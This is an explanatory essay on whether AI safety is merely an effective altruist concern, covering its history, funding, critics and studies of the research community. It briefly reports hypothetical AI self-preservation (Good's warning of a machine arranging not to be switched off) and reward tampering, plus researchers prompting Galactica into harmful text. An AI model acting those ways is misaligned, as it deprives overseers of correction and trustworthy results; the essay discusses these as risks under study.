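# Is AI Safety Only an Effective Altruist Concern? The Evidence, and What Would Widen Its Support

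## How AI safety came to be associated with effective altruism

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some people use the term for all such harm, including harm from biased hiring software or faulty medical software. Others use it mainly for catastrophes, especially existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety in this narrower sense developed alongside effective altruism.

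Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers will do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. By September 2026, many people knew it mainly for its fear of AI, and *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that American officials were attacking it by name.

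### The worry before the movement

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, lectured in Chicago on what learning machines might do to their owners. The printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Some checkers programs already studied their own past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, beat the people who had programmed them.

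Wiener argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism can then arrive too late to matter. The owner therefore has to get the goal right at the start, but people are bad at stating goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine trained on a war game with the wrong scoring rules could win on points at the expense of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call the challenge of ensuring this the alignment problem.

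The British statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could do the same again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected such a machine too soon, forecasting that one would more probably than not exist before the year 2000 (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

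Good and Wiener were not the only early writers to worry about intelligent machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) lists Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted every machine destroyed, and Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. It also lists Good's 1970 warning that a clever machine might arrange not to be switched off, and his call for an association to study the matter. The list mixes novels with scholarship, and its compiler, Luke Muehlhauser, had a stake in the subject because he then headed an institute devoted to it. But the dates are enough to show that these concerns came before effective altruism. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024), which criticizes the field's focus on extinction, traces that focus to the same cybernetic sources.

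In 2000, thirty years after Good's request, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute, which effective altruists would later encounter. Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial intelligence, but Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligent system might be a danger to everyone, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins explicitly from Good's 1965 argument. In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Ord worked there, and the institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the later closeness between AI safety and effective altruism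 probably owes as much to sharing offices as to any argument.

### From malaria nets to machines

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable, that is, how far extra effort would go towards solving it. Written as a product, the estimate is:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (percent more resources per extra dollar)

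The last factor measures how neglected a field is. An extra dollar is a thousand times larger as a percentage increase for a field that spends $1 million a year than for one that spends $1 billion.

Malaria nets do well on this test because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and trials have measured the effects of nets. The test isn't limited to poverty or health, and members soon applied it to other problems. They judged AI to be enormous in scale and almost untouched by other donors. It did worst on tractability, because nobody knew what work at the time would help with machines that did not yet exist.

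Effective altruists could justify work on AI safety despite their uncertainty by its expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, because the possible benefit was so large. In an invented example, a $10 million research program lowers by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. The program saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than the several thousand dollars that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If the true reduction is one in a hundred million, each life costs $125,000, far more than with nets. No trial can show which probability is right. Most of the disagreement over whether AI belonged on effective altruism's list of causes is about how much to trust such estimates.

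Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, raised the stakes further for the effective altruists who hold it, though not all do. Bostrom published the best-known calculation of those stakes in 2013. If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth a hundred million lives. Anyone who accepts this calculation will find it hard to keep buying bed nets, but people can reject it and still worry about AI if they think the danger to people now alive is more than tiny.

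*History of effective altruism*, an entry on a forum run by the movement, credits two works with changing many members' priorities: Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis on shaping the far future and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 813 people counted themselves as members, and their most popular cause was still global poverty, according to *History of effective altruism*. MIRI came fourth among the charities, behind three that GiveWell had rated highly, two that fought disease and one that gave cash to the poor.

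### The funder who changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who did most to bring large sums into the field, began as a doubter. He had co-founded GiveWell, whose readers kept asking about Yudkowsky's institute. GiveWell (2010) replied that it did not look like a strong opportunity for a donor. Beckstead was one of the commenters who wanted to hear more about existential risk. In 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections at length. He argued that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent pursuing its own goals, whereas most software, such as a route planner, works out the best answer and shows it to the user. He also thought that a plan to build one all-powerful "friendly" machine, with no chance to test the theory first, was more than 90% likely to end badly even if its designers did their best.

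Four years later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, admitted that he had once seen AI risk as "a strange preoccupation of the EA community". The experts' silence had bothered him most. He had guessed that AI researchers had good reasons for not worrying but did not bother to give them. After getting to know the researchers and watching how they received Bostrom's book, he concluded that no academic field was responsible for studying the question. That was a respectable reason to change his mind, and it also explains how a small movement could come to dominate the subject, because hardly anyone else was working on it.

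By then Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell and was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 6 May 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. The concern was "transformative AI", which Karnofsky defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

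Karnofsky made the full case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the three EA criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and argued that both misuse and accidents could then be catastrophic on a global scale. He found that only a few organisations were working on the risks, that most of them were connected to EA, and that few of their staff had experience in mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his main reservation, but conversations about concrete technical problems, such as a system learning to tamper with its own reward signal, had reduced it.

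The argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people, since a one-in-ten chance within 20 years matters to people already alive. Its author also thought that government regulation of AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or worse. He listed the risk that Open Philanthropy was thinking inside an "echo chamber" of its own advisers and the EA community. As a partial check, staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, but the check was weak because most of the researchers had given the question little thought and a few prominent likely skeptics had declined to talk.

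In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI that critics still bring up. It was worth $30 million over three years, and OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. Open Philanthropy got no equity, but Karnofsky got a seat on the board, where he would oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justifies the grant more by this influence than by anything the money would buy. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would matter far more than any group that only studied risk.

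Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic in 2021. According to Scribner, neither has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. OpenAI did not originate in EA. Its early backers included Elon Musk, who never joined the movement, and Open Philanthropy began funding the laboratory when it was already running. But after 2017, anyone could use the funder's own website to link the movement to the leading AI companies.

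### FTX and the OpenAI board

Few people outside the technology world had reason to care about any of this until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his fortune at FTX, had taken up EA as a student after MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot of money and giving it away than by working for a charity. FTX's charitable foundation opened in 2021 and backed longtermist projects, including AI safety, through a fund that Beckstead ran. Bankman-Fried also led a large investment in Anthropic. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them because billions of dollars of their money had gone to his trading firm. The foundation closed the same month, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

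The fraud has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it meant that many people first heard of effective altruism as the philosophy of the man who committed it. It also gave critics an example of what can happen when someone trusts his own calculations about the greater good.

The second shock came on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many investors were furious. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

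Two of the four OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman had EA connections. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the firing on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and that explanation spread quickly. It doesn't fit the other two directors well. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, were not known as effective altruists, and Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

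The stated reasons point to a loss of trust. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, and the company's summary of March 2024 attributes it to a breakdown in the relationship and rules out concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only that summary, and it had an interest in calming the situation. Toner's account, given two months later, gives safety a larger role. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board over a research paper he disliked. Safety therefore probably contributed to the dismissal as one of the subjects on which the directors felt misled. The public record does not show how far EA ideas shaped what Toner and McCauley were willing to risk, but under OpenAI's own charter, directors already had to put humanity ahead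 of investors.

### A separate tradition: AI ethics

By the time effective altruists took up AI, other scholars had long been studying the harm that computers were already doing. AI ethics, which studies the present social harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for, grew out of computer ethics, civil-rights law and the social study of technology. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems in 1996, four years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

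Wang describes how the two traditions came to use the word "safety" differently. In the ethics tradition, as in conventional safety engineering, a system is unsafe if it does harm while working normally, as when an automated welfare system treats poor applicants unjustly. In the tradition that runs from Wiener to Bostrom, the main fear is a rare disaster that would strike everybody. Many ethics researchers also object to describing the danger as one to everybody, because this obscures who gets hurt first. Vice President Kamala Harris put this objection to a British summit on AI safety at the start of November 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

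## What the dismissal claims, and whether it follows

Harris was arguing about which harms should be called "existential", but people who call AI safety an effective altruist preoccupation are usually giving a reason to ignore it. Their remark makes at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The worry began with effective altruism. Dates settle this, and Wiener's lecture of 1959 and Good's paper of 1965 show that it is false. What the movement did was turn a scattered worry into a field with grants and salaries.
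- Only effective altruists hold it. Surveys bear on this, as do records of who works in the field. A single informed outsider refutes the literal claim, so it is more useful to ask how many outsiders there are and whether they came to the view by themselves.
- It rests on the movement's moral premises. Here the test is an argument: take away a premise, such as the equal importance of people not yet born, and see whether the conclusion still stands.
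- It is therefore unfounded, or self-serving. Whether it is unfounded depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. Whether it is self-serving depends on who gains from it. A locksmith who warns of burglars profits from the warning, and there may still be burglars.

The dismissal depends mostly on the inference marked by "therefore". The best critics rarely make that inference. They make more specific charges, some of which still hold after the replies.

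### Money and ideology

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, Timnit Gebru (2022) argues that the effective altruism movement's money is making AI more dangerous. She says many effective altruists think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, is probably inevitable. They therefore try to make sure it is benevolent, and wealthy sympathizers fund laboratories that try to build it.

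The Wired essay traces the consequences through OpenAI. The lab set out to build "beneficial" AGI, and its text-predicting model GPT-3 started a race to build larger ones. Gebru and her co-authors warned in a 2021 paper that such models would produce hateful text and disinformation in bulk, and she says Google fired her over it. In November 2022, Meta withdrew the public demo of its science model Galactica after three days because researchers had got it to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. OpenAI lifted a limit on sharing realistic faces after newer firms such as Stability AI called such measures paternalistic.

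Some of Gebru's argument is hard to rebut, because Open Philanthropy did fund OpenAI, Bankman-Fried did put money into Anthropic, and both companies are in the race she describes. But commercial competition alone explains much of her evidence. Meta, for example, was not an effective altruist project. Her list of funders also includes Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, but the only links to the movement that her Wired essay gives for them are conference talks and, in Musk's case, praise for longtermism. One commenter on a copy of the essay posted to the movement's own forum thought that Gebru had made a good case elsewhere about present harms, but had wrongly inferred from shared investors that safety research serves those investors.

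Gebru's argument is also an odd basis for dismissing AI safety. If a race to build ever more general systems is dangerous, somebody needs to work on reducing that danger. She objects to who does that work and how they do it.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, then extended the charge from money to ideas. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) dates their acronym, TESCREAL, which covers seven overlapping outlooks, to 2023. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance humans. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman life spreading through space, and singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, try to reason better. The other two outlooks are effective altruism and longtermism.

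In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes what Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies have in common. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and keep its discriminatory attitudes and fixation on IQ. In their view, the ideologies also share a story about the end of the world, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction, and have great influence over technology companies.

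In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres offers Nick Bostrom as an example. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, anticipates the singularity, helped to found longtermism and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists. Torres also groups "doomers" with accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Both imagine digital minds colonizing space, and they differ mainly on how likely AI is to kill everyone first.

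One part of the argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on where the ideas behind AGI came from. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use. Gebru and Torres call a system that is supposed to do everything "unscoped" and inherently unsafe, because nobody can draw up an adequate test for it. They want developers to build systems with stated purposes instead. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that people building AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

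The fullest reply comes from the writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the acronym picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share and seldom state. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will do much to shape humanity's future, just as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist can fear AI and have no interest in settling space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who think AI might drive us extinct within 30 years will worry about it, while people who don't will worry more about climate change.

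This reply shows that the family tree is not a good reason for disbelief. It does not refute the argument about unscoped systems, but that argument supports caution about advanced AI. According to Brennan, Torres favors a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement's leaders put AI first from the start, concealed this, and used global poverty to attract recruits. Her evidence is a series of forum posts. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who took the arguments seriously, existential risk "dwarfed" the relief of poverty. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it brought people to "the actual plot". The blogger Scott Alexander advised supporters in 2015 to be "kind of quiet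 about it in public-facing spaces".

The posts are embarrassing. They show that several influential members thought malaria nets would promote the movement better than AI risk would, but not that the whole movement shared one hidden plan. In 2012 Karnofsky, who later directed the movement's largest budget, publicly criticized Yudkowsky's institute. The posts also count against the idea that fear of AI is a pretext, since people who play down a belief because it sounds strange presumably hold it.

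### Inevitability and false precision

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems treat people, has a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say the group takes long-term risks seriously. But they reject AGI as the sole focus of policy and make three objections to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about it.

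They object first to technological determinism, saying that longtermists treat AGI as a fixed fact that policy must work around, although governments could choose to promote or avoid it. As a result, they argue, citizens discuss how to align the coming superintelligence but never what kinds of AI they want or who should build them. This objection is fair to people who founded laboratories because they thought somebody else would build AGI anyway, but less fair to those who want to stop its development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, called for laboratories to pause the largest training runs for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) counts more than 30,000 signatories, who would not have signed if they thought the technology could not be stopped.

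The charge of false precision is about probabilities. We can measure the odds of a coin toss by repeating it, but the odds of AGI by some date come from asking experts what they think. If someone multiplies a guess of 1% by the value of a practically endless future, the product outweighs any present concern. Loi and colleagues suspect that this method also favors dangers that are easy to model. For example, longtermists give much less attention to the possibility that human rights violations could erode democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against some threat to human survival.

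The complaint about the multiplication is sound. But anyone assessing something that has never happened before has to guess how likely it is, and AlgorithmWatch is guessing too when it calls its own route to collapse comparably plausible. A reasonable response is to work with a range of probabilities and to distrust any conclusion that depends on multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one.

The last objection is that preventing extinction is less politically neutral than it looks. Everyone opposes extinction, but longtermist calculations leave out dignity and rights, which can't be multiplied. Loi and colleagues conclude that the longtermist framework "is designed to override the other". Someone who acts on Bostrom's calculation of 10^16 future lives would find this objection hard to answer, but it doesn't apply to anyone who fears for people now alive. Loi and colleagues also accept that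 future people matter.

### Distraction and regulatory capture

Gebru and AlgorithmWatch both think that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild this argument from newspaper interviews, blog posts and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

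- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it helps companies turn the conversation towards the future;
- it leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet.

The second premise is that, if these effects occur, the talk distracts from real harm.

For each claimed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present problems. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of existential risk does. Politicians have also kept acting on present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models, and President Biden's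 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence largely fails to support the argument. They acknowledge that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

One author works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer. The paper's examples are also few and mostly American. They show that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm, but they don't rule out that some people working on present harm lost funding or attention. Experimenters have since tested directly whether attention to one kind of harm distracts from the other.

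Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. An AI company that warns of catastrophe may look powerful to investors and responsible to ministers. It may win licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, or delay rules on the products it already sells. Loi and colleagues point out that extinction is a convenient topic for such a company, because its profits are safe if the disaster never comes and no longer matter if it does. AlgorithmWatch fears that effective altruism will leave companies with too little regulation, while Weiss-Blatt fears too much. In Techdirt, she warns that effective altruists are lobbying for strict licensing, curbs on open-source models and criminal liability for developers.

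Swoboda and colleagues come closest to a reply when they discuss executives. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and telling legislators that your product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped them from warning officials about safety risks, so the company does not seem eager to advertise danger. Many academics with nothing to sell also signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk.

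So companies probably didn't invent the worry. They can still exploit it, because a firm can warn of danger in general and fight every particular bill. Testing the charge therefore requires asking of each rule who drafted it, whom it burdens, and whether the companies that praise regulation still support rules that would bind them. People who accept the danger can share this suspicion, and some complain that effective altruism is too close to the AI companies.

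### What a belief's origin can show

Advanced AI could be dangerous even if every charge about money, ancestry and motive were true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is still sound. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers both inside and outside the safety camp have made this point about AI, arguing that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believe.

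Origins matter more when people ask others to take their word. If a hundred people who have read the same books, attend the same workshops and depend on the same funder all say that AI is dangerous, they may all have made the same mistake. Galton's idea helps to measure the problem. Let each of n people estimate a risk with the same typical error, and let r be the average correlation between their errors. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one person's estimate. For k independent people it would be 1/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices that the group is worth:

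effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 opinions and r = 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A thousand such opinions still count as about 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Ten independent outsiders raise the total to about 13.3, provided that the hundred insiders together get the weight of roughly three people. A plain average of all 110 opinions would lose most of that gain, with an effective number of only about 3.9.

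The 0.3 is illustrative. At r = 0.05 the hundred voices count as about 17 independent ones, and at r = 0.6 as fewer than two. We can't determine r from agreement alone, because r measures shared error, and a hundred good thermometers agree because they are all correct. Not every outsider is independent, either. A professor who began to worry after reading Bostrom has drawn on the same source as the insiders. Critics of AI safety also share journals, conferences and friends, so their numbers should be discounted in the same way.

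A sceptic should therefore give little weight to another hundred signatures from inside the movement, and a good deal to the opinion of researchers outside it. This discount applies only to testimony, because the strength of an argument that outsiders can check, or an experiment they can repeat, doesn't depend on how many members endorse it.

### Whether the case needs longtermism

People who say that AI safety depends on effective altruism's moral premises usually mean that it depends on longtermism. Some arithmetic shows when that is true. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would reduce the chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive by one hundredth of its current value, whatever that is, and that the calculation leaves out people not yet born.

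| Chance that AI kills everyone alive | Expected deaths | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $12.5 billion |

At a chance of one in a hundred, the work is more cost-effective than malaria nets. At one in a thousand, it is less cost-effective than nets but still very good value by government standards. American transport officials, for example, value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they judge a safety rule. Even at one in a million, the work about breaks even by that standard. At one in a billion, the spending could be justified only by counting huge numbers of future people, and AlgorithmWatch's objections then apply in full.

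The assumption that $1 billion would reduce the risk by one hundredth is made up, and the answer depends on it as much as on the size of the risk. People who work on AI safety do not generally hold the estimate in the bottom row. Brennan observes that they tend to expect very powerful AI well before 2100, and that no significant number of them have rearranged their lives because of a one-in-a-billion chance.

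The case also doesn't depend on expected values. Someone who thinks in terms of rights can say that a company has no right to expose strangers to a one-in-a-hundred chance of death without their consent. So the case doesn't require longtermism, though longtermism does change some priorities. Under longtermism, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people, and people alive today may have to make larger sacrifices.

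### Who counts as working on AI safety

Whether only effective altruists care about AI safety also depends on what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions. The Safety Conception is the broad sense of the term, and the Catastrophic Conception is the narrow sense, which is tied to future systems. The Engineering Conception counts only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. The choice of definition affects whose work gets funded, what researchers read and whom politicians consult as experts.

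The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad Safety Conception. Most technical work called safety consists of experiments on existing models, and it bears on small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A narrow definition shuts out people who understand part of the problem. It also makes "safety-washing" easier, since a company can talk about distant catastrophe while resisting effective rules. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop keeping separate teams for ethics and safety.

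An obvious worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. They answer that work on catastrophe would have to be judged on merit, and they suspect that it would not come out ahead. Their comparison is somewhat unfair, because an ideal field that chooses every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent is bound to do better than fields that work under a restriction. In a real field, they note, researchers find it much easier to do and to assess work on systems that already exist. A broad field could therefore come to neglect dangers that have not happened yet, even if those were the worst ones.

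Definitions also affect what researchers find when they measure the field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) extends Gebru and Torres's critique by using a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. But each paper could go into only one class, and the instructions defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Part of the gap therefore came from the sorting rules. This does little to weaken Silva's main complaint, which is that the prevailing definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

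If AI safety is defined broadly, Gebru and AlgorithmWatch both work on it, and the claim that only effective altruists care about it is false. If it is defined narrowly, the claim needs evidence about who fears a catastrophe and why. Advocates of the field also have to keep to one definition, rather than use the broad one to count their supporters and the narrow one to decide who gets the money.

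## Studies of the research community and its papers

Researchers who have studied the AI safety field since 2022 have reached results that seem to conflict, mostly because they looked in different places. Some observed the community and describe a close circle built around effective altruist ideas. Others mapped co-authorship and found that safety researchers write mostly with one another and seldom with ethics researchers. Those who read the published papers found mostly ordinary engineering and little about extinction.

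### Inside the community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues set out to write an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on observing what its members do. Ahmed said in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she had kept meeting people from this community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She described it as tight-knit, with members in influential places, and said she wanted to see what Sam Bankman-Fried's money would do for it.

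The five published their findings in 2024 as *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of evidence and who seek to influence policy. An abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's center for information technology policy, names four activities that sustain it:

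- Online community-building: career advisers and web forums bring newcomers in and keep members talking to each other.
- Forecasting: members estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and the estimates tell others how urgent the work is.
- Research papers: these turn a general worry into technical problems that somebody can work on.
- Prize competitions: these pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions the community has chosen.

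The activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, and chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI. The student later builds language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evening. Throughout, people outside the community have little influence on what the student believes about AI.

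Not everyone near the effective altruist community shares its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used money from FTX's fund to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and saw it as just another grant. People wearing effective altruist merchandise would tell her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention that a project was related to effective altruism. Counting everyone who took the money would therefore overstate the number of effective altruists in AI safety, while counting only those who use the label in public would understate it.

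*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, highlights two of the ethnography's warnings: that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that it risks becoming a monoculture. Agreement among its members counts for less as evidence the closer the community comes to being a monoculture.

But climate scientists also form an "epistemic community", with their own training and journals, so the term isn't an accusation in itself. The ethnographers studied the places where this community gathers and chose not to examine AI ethics in any depth, so their findings can't show how much safety research goes on elsewhere. Their paper came out in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that also carried Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, and the contributors reviewed one another's drafts. That doesn't make the observations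 wrong, but readers who distrust the safety community for being a closed circle have a similar reason to be cautious about this paper.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They drew up 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model discard those that were off topic, which left 6,442 papers.

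Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one. Each author's score came from the same calculation applied to all their papers combined.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
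| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Using only the 4,564 authors in the bottom row, Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves:

homophily = collaborations between two authors of the same kind / all collaborations

Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The total is higher than both because a collaboration between the two groups counts once in the total and once against each group. Out of every 1,000 collaborations, the three percentages imply about 469 within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. Adding the 169 to each group's count makes safety's figure 469 out of 638 and ethics' 362 out of 531.

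Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Yet 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, and the counts of 469, 362 and 169 add up to 1,000, which leaves no separate category for them. Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned mixed authors to one side or left them out. In the first case, many of the supposed specialists have published on both subjects. In the second, the 83.1% describes only collaborations among the other 49% of authors.

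The 51% figure doesn't show that half of these researchers work seriously in both fields. A single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, and people who write more papers have more chances to use one.

Another reason to think that 83.1% overstates the divide is that authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote their only two papers together will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors, which is a sensible check against chance but can't correct for this built-in resemblance, because shuffling removes it. Still, if authors had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one group. Some of the gap between 50% and 83% is probably real separation.

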